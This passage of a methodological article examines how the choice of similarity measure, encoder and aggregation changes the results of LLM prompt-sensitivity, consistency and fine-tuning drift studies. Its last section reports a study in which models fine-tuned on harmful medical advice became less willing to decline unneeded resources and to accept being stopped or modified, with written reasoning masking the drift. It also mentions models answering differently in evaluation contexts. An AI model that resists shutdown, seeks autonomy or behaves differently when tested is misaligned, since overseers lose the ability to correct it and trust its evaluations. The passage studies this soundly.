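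The cluster bootstrap is unreliable when there are few groups. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), it then tends to understate the uncertainty. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which used 20 test items with 84 answers to each, one p-value instead rose from 0.025 to 0.18 under the cluster bootstrap. The researchers kept 0.025 as their main result because the higher figure came from a few resamples with hardly any harmful answers, and the effect pointed the same way in 99.5% of the resamples. They may be right about the direction, but 20 items are too few to make either p-value reliable, and collecting more answers to the same 20 would hardly help.

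## How the measure changes the result of a sensitivity analysis

Two evaluators who make the same change to a prompt and collect the same answers can still disagree about whether the model is sensitive to the change if they measure the answers differently. Rauba and colleagues repeated one experiment with different distances, encoders and similarity scores, and their results show how large such disagreements can be.

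### Eight roles and a medical question

Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, then asked it again after an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". Four of the roles were medical: doctor, nurse, medical practitioner and medical supervisor. The others were a comedian, a robot from the future, a child, and a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They expected the answers to change only under the non-medical roles. They used OpenAI's ada-002 encoder and their permutation test, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the effect size.

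With GPT-4, the shift was significant for the comedian (0.32) and the reviewer (0.28), but not for the child (0.27), the doctor (0.22) or the robot (0.15). With GPT-3.5, it was significant for the robot, the reviewer and the child. No medical role produced a significant shift in either model, which fits the prediction. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with significant shifts for three non-medical roles and no medical ones, although Rauba and colleagues report that smaller models did not show it. The other six models had seven significant shifts under medical roles and three under non-medical roles.

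Of the 72 combinations of role and model, 18 were significant at the 5% level. About four would be significant by chance if no role had any effect, so some of the shifts are almost certainly real, but we can't tell which from the table. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0007. Only the comedian role with GPT-4 and with Llama had p-values below 0.001, so at most two of the 18 results would remain significant. The results also don't justify concluding that GPT-4 reacts to a reviewer but not to a child, because the effect sizes differ by only 0.01.

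### Swapping the distance, the encoder and the similarity score

Rauba and colleagues then repeated the role experiment with six distances, four encoders, and four word-overlap scores in place of cosine similarity. The table shows how many of each detected a significant shift.

| Role | Distances (of 6) | Encoders (of 4) | Word-overlap scores (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Nurse | 3 | 3 | 3 |
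| Medical practitioner | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical supervisor | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Comedian | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot from the future | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| NeurIPS reviewer | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Child | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Only the child role produced a significant shift every time, but it was one of the roles that had no significant effect on GPT-4 in the main experiment.

The significance decisions depended on the distance used, although the paper's summary table describes them as consistent. The test detected a shift for all eight roles with each of three versions of energy distance, for three roles with Euclidean or Wasserstein distance, and for two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The energy distances probably gave the test more power. They probably compare the embeddings directly, while the others compare collections of similarity scores, which don't record the direction in which the answers moved. A permutation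 test has the same false alarm rate whichever distance it uses, so the energy results are good evidence that the medical roles did shift the answers a little. The energy distance computed from ordinary Euclidean distances between answers was 0.04 to 0.07 for the medical roles, 0.05 for the robot, 0.30 for the comedian and 0.36 for the child.

The choice of encoder changed the result for five of the eight creative roles. With ada-002, only the robot, the reviewer and the child showed a shift, whereas all eight roles did with Jasper, Stella and Kalm. Those three encoders also ranked the roles by effect size similarly (rank correlations of at least 0.88), but their correlations with ada-002 were only 0.50 to 0.72. The child had the largest effect under all four encoders, while the comedian came second under three and fourth under ada-002. These figures, from the paper's appendix, support its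 main text, which describes the results as sensitive to the encoder, but its summary table lists the effects as consistent across encoders.

The analyses may have differed in more than the encoder. Effects of 0.17 to 0.21 were not significant with ada-002, while effects of 0.02 and 0.03 were significant with the other encoders. The floor set by sampling noise was evidently much lower for those three encoders. An encoder can lower the floor by spreading the similarity scores differently across the bins, but a larger sample or wider bins can also lower it.

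**Word overlap.** Rauba and colleagues warn that BLEU and ROUGE are highly sensitive to small changes. BLEU gave the comedian an effect of 0.65, about twice the embedding-based effects. But the overlap scores detected a significant shift in only 14 of 32 tests, compared with 27 of 32 for the encoders. No overlap score detected a significant shift for the reviewer, although every distance and every encoder did.

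Some of this disagreement has causes other than the measures. The distance and encoder comparisons both include the default combination of ada-002 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the robot's effect with that combination was significant in only one of them. Prompt length also mattered. With 600-token prompts, three of the four medical roles had significant effects and the comedian did not. No role had a significant effect with prompts of 800 or more tokens.

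The stability across encoders isn't enough to establish the "genuine semantic shifts" described in the appendix, because all four encoders may be sensitive to style, and a comedian and a child each have a distinctive style. The experiment doesn't show whether any role changed the medical advice.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

A scoring rule can also make a model look sensitive when its answers hardly change. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 prompt formats. For multiple-choice questions, the usual automatic scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Under that scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the formats, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When an LLM judge instead read the model's written answers and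 compared them with the correct one, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, but a standard deviation of 0.005 across 12 formats allows a range of about 0.02 at most, so 0.017 is more likely.)

The ranking of models also became more stable. For four open models on the same questions, the average rank correlation between formats rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

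Hua and colleagues' conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation holds for average accuracy, but less well for individual questions. When people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, at least one prompt format changed whether the answer was right for 27% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can stay the same even when the model gets different questions wrong, so a user who cares about a particular question may still find the model sensitive.

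### Explanations that change while the code does not

An evaluator can check code more directly, by running it. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 problems from the programming site LeetCode and edited each one in up to ten steps. Six models wrote programs for the edited problems, and the researchers ran them on the tests for the original problems. A program that still passes has probably not adapted to the edit.

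One kind of edit replaced ordinary words with jargon. One problem asked for the number of segments of "non-space characters" in a string, and the edits changed the characters to glyphs, then phonemes, then morphemes. All six models still split the string at the spaces.

For the models that reason before answering, the researchers also measured the cosine distance between each written explanation and the explanation for the starting prompt. More than half of the explanations at a distance of 0.30 or more came with code that still passed the original tests. In those cases, an evaluator who compared only the explanations would have reported a large effect where running the code would have shown none.

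That figure needs to be compared with the pass rate for all programs, though. In the jargon experiment, with the function's name hidden, about half of them passed the original tests. If explanations that barely changed came with passing code about as often, the distance carried almost no information about whether the code had changed. Ismailov and Asanova also attribute a median distance of about 0.24 to their first edit, hiding the function's name. But they sampled only one answer per prompt, at temperature 0.7. Two explanations for an unedited prompt would also have differed, so some of the 0.24 is noise. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model ignored the edit, because some edited problems may have the same solution as the original.

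The choice of measure also mattered for the inputs. The researchers measured how much each edit changed the problem text in two ways, using the cosine distance between prompts and a composite of four other scores, including BERTScore and a transport distance. For edits that swapped a key word, such as "max" for "min", one measure was higher when the code adapted than when it did not, and the other was lower. Whether larger edits produce larger reactions therefore depends on how the evaluator measures the edit.

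### POSIX: measuring likelihood instead of text

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure sensitivity without comparing the answers' texts at all. They take a set of $N$ prompts with the same intent, collect one answer $y_j$ to each prompt $x_j$, and check how likely the model would have been to give that answer to each of the other prompts:

$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\left|\ln p_{x_i}(y_j)-\ln p_{x_j}(y_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

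$L_j$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over many sets of prompts. If rewording a question never changes the probability of any answer, the score is 0. If there are two prompts, and each prompt's 12-token answer is ten times less likely under the other prompt, the score is $\ln(10)/12\approx0.19$.

Chatterjee and colleagues argue that the average cosine similarity between answers isn't enough to measure how sensitive a model is to changes in a question. A model may give the same answer to two versions of a question but be far less confident in it the second time. The cosine similarity would be 1, even though another slight change to the question might lead the model to a different answer. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer each time.

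However, likelihood can also change when meaning stays the same. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that two answers can be equivalent in meaning and still have very different probabilities under the two prompts. Rauba and colleagues compare texts instead of probabilities for this reason.

The tablets question shows that the score can be higher when the advice stays the same than when it reverses. Suppose one wording of the question makes the model write "Keep taking your tablets…" and another makes it write "Carry on with the medication…", with each answer ten times less likely under the other wording. The advice is the same, and the score is 0.19. Now suppose the first word is "Keep" with probability 0.6 and "Stop" with probability 0.4 under one wording, and the reverse under the other, while the rest of the answer doesn't change. If the model always picks the likelier word, the advice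 reverses, but the score is only $\ln(0.6/0.4)/12\approx0.03$.

POSIX therefore measures how much the prompt's wording affects the model's probabilities, not how much the output's meaning changes. It also requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

### Are chat models more sensitive?

POSIX and a newer measure, IPS, lead to different conclusions about chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question. IPS is the average relative change in the largest contributions when the prompt's format changes, and it ranges from 0 to 2. The table shows both measures for four pairs of models, with the base model first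 and the chat version second.

| Model | POSIX, multiple choice, new formats | POSIX, open-ended, paraphrases | IPS, multiple choice, new formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.66 | 1.72 → 1.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.25 → 0.41 | 1.66 → 1.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.24 → 0.30 | 1.75 → 1.63 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.28 → 0.63 | 1.70 → 1.59 |

For new formats on multiple-choice questions, both measures show the chat version to be less sensitive in three of the four pairs. On open-ended questions, all four chat models are more sensitive to paraphrases by POSIX, but Qin and colleagues found chat models less sensitive on open-ended tasks too. One possible explanation is that chat models concentrate their probability on fewer wordings, so a harmless change of wording lowers the likelihood more.

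Qin and colleagues also tried plain distances between the models' internal states, and rejected them partly because cosine and Euclidean distance gave contradictory results. But by their own figures, the two distances give the same answer about which version is more stable for 13 of 15 pairs of models. Both differ more from IPS, by which the chat version is more stable in almost all pairs, compared with seven by cosine similarity and nine by Euclidean distance. This counts against the distances only if chat models really are more stable, which is the point in dispute. Labelling the meaning of a sample of answers from each pair of models would provide a check that doesn't depend on any of these measures.

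### gSMILE: which words in the prompt caused the change

Some sensitivity analyses also try to identify the words responsible. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, do this in four steps:

1. Make many versions of the prompt by removing or replacing words.
2. Collect the model's answer to each version $j$, and compute $\Delta_j$, the Word Mover's Distance (the cost of moving one text's words onto the other's) between it and the answer to the original prompt.
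3. Compute the distance $\delta_j$ between each version and the original prompt, and give the version a weight $w_j=e^{-(\delta_j/\sigma)^2}$, so that close versions count more. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts $\Delta_j$ from the list $z_j$ of which words the version kept or changed.

The regression chooses the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

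$$\sum_j w_j\left(\theta_0+\theta^\top z_j-\Delta_j\right)^2$$

and each word's coefficient is its attribution, which the software displays as a heatmap. For "What is the meaning of life?", the words "meaning" and "life" stood out in all three models tested.

A different distance would change $\Delta_j$ and therefore the heatmap. Suppose that replacing "normal" with "low" in the tablets question changes the answer from "Keep taking your tablets…" to "Stop taking your tablets…", while replacing "tablets" with "medication" produces the harmless paraphrase. Word Mover's Distance moves roughly nine times as much weight for the paraphrase as for the reversal, so if the moves are all about equally long, "tablets" gets roughly nine times the attribution of "normal". With the cosine distances from Nikiema and colleagues (0.14 for synonyms and 0.10 for a negation), "tablets" gets only 1.4 times the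 attribution of "normal". If the distance is 0 for the same advice and 1 for different advice, "normal" gets all the attribution.

Dehghani and colleagues chose Word Mover's Distance because the regression fitted well with it. When they used it for both prompts and answers, the regression explained 71% of the weighted variation in the answer distances, against 32% with cosine distance for both. But a good fit shows only that the distance is easy to predict from the words in the prompt, which could be for superficial reasons, such as answers repeating words from the question. The researchers also compared the distances on only about 30 versions of one prompt. With 256 versions, the Word Mover's Distance figure for the same model fell from 71% to 43%.

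### Reporting two measures that disagree

An evaluator should choose the main measure in advance and report the results from both. With 14 tests per role to choose from, someone could use the data from Rauba and colleagues to support either conclusion about the medical roles.

Each measure also needs its own baselines from repeated runs and harmless paraphrases, because raw values on different scales aren't comparable. With these baselines, the pattern of disagreement among the measures suggests what to check.

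| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Two distances rank the edits alike, but only one finds a significant shift | One test has more power | Collect more answers and compare the effect with the smallest one that matters |
| Embedding distance rises, but the advice labels stay the same | A change in style, length or added detail | Read the pairs that moved furthest |
| Advice labels change, but embedding distance barely does | A reversal in a few words | Check the changed labels by hand |
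| Likelihoods change, but the sampled answers keep their meaning | New wording, or a model close to changing its answer | Sample more answers and label them |

Edits with a known correct effect can help show which measure to trust. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues changed details that shouldn't affect the advice on heart disease, such as the patient's name, and details that should, such as cholesterol or diabetes. When they compared models on these edits, Phi-3 did best at an allowed false alarm rate of 1% and Mistral 7B did best at 5%. An evaluator could compare measures in the same way by keeping the model fixed, but would first have to read the answers to confirm that the advice changed when it should have. Otherwise a measure could score badly because the model failed to change its advice.

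For two of the roles, a report might read:

Adding "Act as a doctor" to the prompt shifted the answers slightly (energy distance 0.06, p < 0.001). "Act as a comedian" shifted them five times as far (0.30, p < 0.001). Neither shift was significant in a second test, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.20 and 0.31). Both tests use embeddings, so these results don't show whether the medical advice changed.

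To replace that last sentence with a finding, the evaluator would have to label the recommendations in each answer and compare the counts.

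## How the measure changes the result of a consistency test

The result of a consistency test depends on how the evaluator scores each pair of answers and how they combine the scores into one figure for the model.

### Three levels of consistency

Suppose a model gives $m$ answers $r_1,\dots,r_m$ to one prompt, and $s(r_i,r_j)$ is the similarity of two of them on a scale from 0 to 1. The consistency of a pair is simply $s(r_i,r_j)$. The consistency of one answer with the rest is its average similarity to them:

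$$C(r_i)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(r_i,r_j)$$

The consistency of the prompt is the average over all the answers, which is also the average over all pairs:

$$C=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}C(r_i)$$

Of the ten answers to the tablets question, seven say to continue, two say to stop and one gives no advice. If $s$ is 1 when two answers give the same advice and 0 otherwise, and an answer's score is its average $s$ with the other nine, each "continue" answer scores 6/9, or 0.67, each "stop" answer 0.11, and the answer without advice 0. The prompt's score is the mean of these ten scores, 0.49. The individual scores show which answers are unusual, which helps in deciding what to withhold from a patient. The prompt's score loses that information. A model that splits evenly between continuing and stopping scores 0.44, hardly less than 0.49, though it is far more likely to give a patient dangerous advice.

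Prompt-level averages of embedding similarity need a baseline, because the raw values depend on the encoder. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) collected 100 replies to each message from several models. Without the chat history, the average similarity was 0.75 to 0.78 between replies from the same model and 0.44 to 0.60 between replies from different models. The range for different models can serve as the baseline, since it shows how similar two replies can be just because they respond to the same message.

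### What nearly 3,000 people rated as consistent

In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested automatic measures against human ratings at all three levels. They took 50 questions about short stories from the reading dataset CoQA and 50 prompts real users had typed into chatbots. They divided the prompts at random among three small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) and collected ten answers to each. Then 2,976 people each rated five pairs of answers on the standard 0 to 5 scale of similarity in meaning. At least five people rated each distinct pair, and the researchers averaged the ratings after dropping the highest and lowest.

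For pairs, they compared these averages with BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and Google's 2018 Universal Sentence Encoder. Over all the pairs, the four measures had similar Spearman correlations with the human ratings, 0.71 to 0.75, so the choice between them seems to matter little at that level. The correlations varied much more between subsets of the data. They were 0.82 to 0.91 for Llama and Gemma on the reading questions, but only 0.51 to 0.70 on the real user prompts.

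Repeated answers may explain part of that gap. Each prompt yields 45 pairs, and 48% of Gemma's pairs and 44% of Llama's were repeats of other pairs, compared with 11% of Mistral's. Any measure gives two identical answers the top score. The paper's methods section describes correlations over all 4,500 pairs, but according to an appendix, the researchers excluded identical answers. If the repeats did count, they made the measures look better on the prompts where the models repeated themselves most.

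The best measure also differed by model. The Universal Sentence Encoder agreed best with people on Llama's answers, and BERTScore agreed best on Mistral's. This may have little to do with the models, because each answered about 33 questions and they had none in common. Mistral's answers were also longer, averaging 134 tokens on the user prompts, compared with 46 for Llama's.

For whole prompts, the encoder's scores had the highest correlation with people's among the existing measures. Even so, it sometimes reversed their order. Wu and colleagues list four prompts with especially large disagreements:

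| Prompt | Model | People | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write something about introversion | Llama | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| What has Williams become with this win? | Gemma | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Summarise a named book | Gemma | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Write a recipe for a unique dessert | Mistral | 0.30 | 0.63 |

People judged the dessert recipes to be the least consistent of the four sets, but they were the most consistent as measured by the encoder. Ten recipes for ten different desserts share a subject, a layout and much of their vocabulary, all of which increase the similarity an encoder measures. A reader who wanted to know what to bake would notice that the dessert was different each time.

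### Semantic entropy and token probabilities

Wu and colleagues added semantic entropy, which groups answers that entail each other, to the measures that compare one answer with the rest. They also tried to predict consistency without comparing answers. For every token in an answer, they recorded four quantities that reflect how sure the model was, such as the token's probability and the entropy of the choice. They took the maximum, minimum, average and sum of each quantity over the answer, and combined the 16 resulting scores in a linear formula fitted to the human ratings.

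Of the 16 scores, the highest entropy at any token correlated best with people's ratings, at 0.75. Combining all 16 scores worked better than semantic entropy, BERTScore and word overlap, and about as well as the Universal Sentence Encoder. The paper's conclusion gives correlations of 0.82 for the combination and 0.81 for the encoder.

That comparison favours the combination, because the researchers fitted it to human ratings but used the encoder without fitting it. They tested the combination on answers left out of the fitting, but ten answers to the same prompt tend to have similar scores. If some of them were in the fitting set and others in the test set, 0.82 is too high. Like POSIX, token probabilities vary with the choice between two wordings of the same advice.

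The result for semantic entropy is partly due to the graded scale people used for their ratings, which puts all-or-nothing measures at a disadvantage. A rater can give a 3 or a 4 to two answers that share most of their content, but semantic entropy can only put them in the same group or in different ones.

### How solid are the human ratings?

Wu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, but they computed it after dropping the highest and lowest rating for each pair, which removes much of the disagreement that alpha is supposed to measure. If rating errors follow a bell curve and each pair has five ratings, random ratings would reach an alpha of about 0.23 after this trimming. An alpha of 0.72 would then correspond to about 0.45 for the untrimmed ratings, well below the minimum of 0.667 that Krippendorff advised even for tentative conclusions.

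Averaging offsets much of this. Under the same assumptions, a perfect measure would have a correlation of just under 0.9 with the trimmed averages. The overall correlation of 0.75 is therefore closer to the highest achievable value than to 1, and some of its shortfall from 1 comes from the raters' noise rather than the measures' errors.

The answers were also short, averaging 53 tokens, and the researchers left out coding questions, so the results may not apply to a page of medical advice. The encoder is old, and in tests by Nikiema and colleagues it rated negated sentences as closer to the original than sentences reworded with synonyms. It could still do well here because answers to the same prompt rarely contradict each other, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well it handles answers that do. Newer encoders might do better, but Wu and colleagues didn't test any, and they didn't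 test an LLM judge.

In *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)*, Akgul, who co-wrote the study, concludes from it that a model can look stable by an automatic measure but seem unpredictable to its users, or the reverse. He therefore advises rechecking the measure against human judgements in each new domain and after major model updates.

### The 2022 study: labels instead of ratings

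Early consistency tests counted two answers as consistent only if they were exactly equal, which works for one-word answers. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) extended these tests to free text by replacing exact equality with any function that detects agreement in meaning, such as BERTScore, an entailment classifier or a paraphrase classifier. They still averaged over pairs of answers.

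They used three automatic methods to paraphrase the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. After filtering the results with a classifier and by hand, they kept 3,962 paraphrases and collected answers to them from four sizes of OPT, an open model from Meta. Three volunteers then labelled 903 pairs of answers from a sample of 100 questions as consistent or inconsistent. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (another chance-corrected statistic) of 0.84. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the human labels, and its scores for the smallest and largest OPT models when the models always picked the most likely token.

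| Measure | Correlation with people | OPT-125M | OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.70 | 26.1 | 27.4 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| Paraphrase classifier | 0.52 | 27.7 | 37.6 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.32 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Contradiction | −0.28 | 25.7 | 28.6 |

The larger model is clearly more consistent by the paraphrase classifier, but the smaller one is slightly ahead by BERTScore and contradicts itself slightly less. Raj and colleagues conclude that models tend to become more consistent with size, but between these two models only the paraphrase classifier shows a gap of more than three points, and that classifier agreed with human judgments no better than BERTScore did. GPT-3, a much larger model, was the most consistent of the five by every measure, which suggests that the choice of measure matters less when the difference between models is large.

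The correlations come from the answers of one weak model, so the exact values may not hold for other models. Still, entailment did best in the 2022 study, whereas semantic entropy, which depends on entailment, did worse than the sentence encoder in the 2025 study. The two studies also used different kinds of human judgement. Raj and colleagues asked volunteers whether two answers were equivalent, which is close to what an entailment classifier tests. Wu and colleagues asked how similar two answers were, which is what sentence encoders learn to score. The studies differ in many other ways, but an evaluator who validates a measure against graded similarity ratings and then uses it to count contradictions can't assume the validation still holds.

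### Two models that swap places

Suppose two models each answer the tablets question five times. Model X's answers all advise continuing, but each is worded differently and mentions a different side effect. Four of Model Y's answers are "Keep taking your tablets, and ask your doctor at your next visit", and the other is the same sentence with "Stop" instead of "Keep".

Suppose the encoder scores every pair of answers from Model X at 0.86, and every pair in which one answer says "Keep" and the other says "Stop" at 0.90. Nikiema and colleagues found these average scores for synonyms and negations, respectively, with all-MiniLM-L12-v2. Model X's prompt-level consistency is then 0.86. Model Y has six identical pairs, which score 1, and four Keep/Stop pairs, so its consistency is $(6\times1+4\times0.90)/10=0.96$. Labeling each pair by whether its answers give the same advice reverses the ranking,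 with Model X scoring 1 and Model Y scoring $6/10=0.60$.

A better encoder wouldn't necessarily prevent the swap, because people using the 0 to 5 scale could produce it too. In the instructions that Wu and colleagues gave their raters, 3 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but some important information differs. A rater might well give that to two answers with different side effects. For a 2, the example was a pair of sentences in which birds fly out of the nest in one and into it in the other, so a reversal of "Keep" and "Stop" could get a 2. Dividing by 5 gives:

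| Measure | Model X | Model Y | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder similarity | 0.86 | 0.96 | Y |
| Human ratings, 0 to 5 scale | 0.60 | 0.76 | Y |
| Same or different advice | 1.00 | 0.60 | X |

The graded scores count every difference a little, and Model X has many small ones. The labels count only the advice.

The effect on single answers is worse. Akgul suggests that a system automatically discard any answer that scores below a cut-off, or pass it to a person. With the encoder and a cut-off of 0.88, the system would reject all five of Model X's safe answers, which score 0.86 each. It would accept all of Model Y's answers, including the one that says to stop, which scores 0.90. With the labels, that answer scores 0 and Model Y's other four score 0.75.

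### When accuracy hides the changes

How the evaluator aggregates the results can matter as much as the similarity score. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and gave them to 13 models with random sampling turned off. On the factual questions, LLM judges labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers then compared the label for the original wording with the most common label across all the wordings. Their *mismatch rate* is the share of questions where the two labels differ.

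Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, and never by more than 7.3, but the mismatch rates were often much higher. The clearest case is Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model, on 385 TruthfulQA questions. Its accuracy was 16.9% both with the original wording and by majority vote across the wordings, yet its mismatch rate was 23.1%.

The paper's other figures show how accuracy could stay exactly the same despite mismatches on 89 questions. A correct answer was lost on 22 of them and gained on another 22, so these changes cancelled out. The remaining 45 changed between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy but does matter to a user, who is misinformed in one case and told "I don't know" in the other.

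Aggregating the same answers in other ways gives different results. The model was right on every wording for 7.0% of the questions and on at least one wording for 37.4%. Its answers got two or more different labels on 39% of the questions. This last rate depends heavily on the number of paraphrases. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of departing from the model's usual label, two answers would disagree less than 10% of the time, but a set of nine would contain a disagreement 37% of the time. Such rates are therefore not directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of paraphrases.

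Some of the inconsistency also came from the paraphrases. People who checked about 1,250 of them agreed with the automatic filter in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Faghih and colleagues then repeated one mathematical test with a stricter filter, in which GPT-5 also had to accept each paraphrase, and report that their conclusions held. They held for the weaker models, but the mismatch rate of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, so about half of that model's apparent inconsistency may have come from paraphrases that changed the question.

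### Which answers count as the same

The same study contains a real example of two models swapping ranks. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues calculated the chance that two wordings of a problem would get different labels, once with answers coded as right or wrong and once with every distinct value as its own label.

| Model | Average accuracy | Disagreement, right or wrong | Disagreement, by value |
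|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6% | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Llama 3 looks slightly more consistent when answers are labelled only "right" or "wrong", because it is wrong most of the time and all its wrong answers count as the same. When different wrong values count as different answers, it is clearly less consistent. The 0.04 gap in the middle column is small for a sample of about 140 problems, but the 0.15 gap in the last column is much harder to explain by chance.

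Refusals can have a similar effect. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest mismatch rate of all 13 models, 1.8%, but it declined to answer 97% of the questions. GPT-4.1, which answered most of them and got 38% right, had a mismatch rate of 13.9%.

Offering a list of answers raises consistency too, partly because a model that guesses will often guess the same option twice. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026), models answered the same questions in eight languages, with and without options. Agreement by chance was about 25% with options and below 1% without. Corrected for chance, Gemma 2 27B's consistency was still higher with options (0.58) than without (0.24). The format also changed which model benefited more from a training method meant to improve consistency. Qwen 2.5 3B's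 score rose more than Gemma's with options (31% compared with 13%) but less in open answers (15% compared with 20%).

### Cases where the order holds

Changing the measure doesn't always change the ranking. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) measured the average cosine distance between each model's answers to paraphrased instructions. They tested nine models with three encoders and reported the same ranking with each encoder. Old models such as GPT-2 varied far more than GPT-3.5. However, the encoders belong to the same family, and smaller differences were less stable. The gap between the two largest models, GPT-3.5 and MythoMax 13B, was significant with two encoders (p = 0.005 and 0.007) but not quite with the third (p = 0.051).

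At the lower of their two temperatures, the gap between those two models was not significant with any of the three encoders (p = 0.095, 0.11 and 0.24). Li and colleagues also combined the scores from all three, which gave p = 0.01. But the three sets of scores are for the same answers, so treating them as separate evidence makes the sample look three times as large as it is.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared different chatbots' reasons for their judgements, using three encoders with different designs and a measure based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. The four measures ranked the pairs of chatbots similarly, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.98. However, some of the measured similarity came from topic words that all the chatbots used for a given item. Agreement between measures that respond to these words does not by itself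 show that the chatbots' reasons are alike.

The order can also change because evaluators mean different things by consistency. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) asked three models to rank items and tested how much the results varied between runs and how consistent the judgements were within a single run. Qwen was the most stable between runs on all four datasets, but the least consistent within a run.

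## How the measure changes the result of a drift check after fine-tuning

A drift check can measure how much a model's answers have changed, or test whether they have changed in a way that matters. If a clinic fine-tunes a chatbot on its own leaflets, every answer to the tablets question may take on the leaflets' wording while the advice stays the same. Another fine-tune might leave the wording alone but double the share of "stop" answers. An embedding distance would probably be much larger for the first change, while a count of the recommended actions would detect only the second.

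### Rising doses of harmful advice

A drift check is easier to test on models that have drifted by a controlled amount. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning two open models on 6,000 medical questions. Each question had a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, and Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100% while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The two models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly.

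The main test questions were not about medicine. They covered three kinds of behaviour:

- Self-interest: does the model decline resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need? (30 questions, each in six paraphrases.)
- Oversight: does it accept being stopped or modified? (30 questions, each in six paraphrases.)
- Harmful requests: does it refuse them? (35 questions from a public benchmark.)

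Kaplan kept only questions where no reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer was aligned (acceptable), and counted hedged answers as not aligned. A larger language model then classified every reply. On a sample of 60 replies, its labels matched the reviewers' 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position. But Kaplan reviewed only 20 of those replies, and the reviewer that covered all 60 was an AI assistant.

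Drift in this study is the change in the percentage of aligned answers, compared with the same model fine-tuned on correct advice only. Every model version answered each question twice, which gave a null comparison between two samples from the same version. Across 40 versions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, but in both directions, so the average signed difference was 0.6 points. The table shows the self-interest drift in percentage points.

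| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the measured drift for the same weights was 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and 30.4 points with reasoning off. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have reported no drift. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to reduce the measured drift, though that result is less certain. Reasoning may have this effect because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it.

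Kaplan also measured how far the models' internal activations had moved in directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. With 75% harmful training data, Qwen's power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to the fully harmful version's. But fine-tuning on correct advice had already moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content added, without making the model's behaviour more self-interested. Like an embedding distance, the reading can be used to detect a change, but judging whether the change is harmful requires a suitable comparison.

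### Choices that can hide drift

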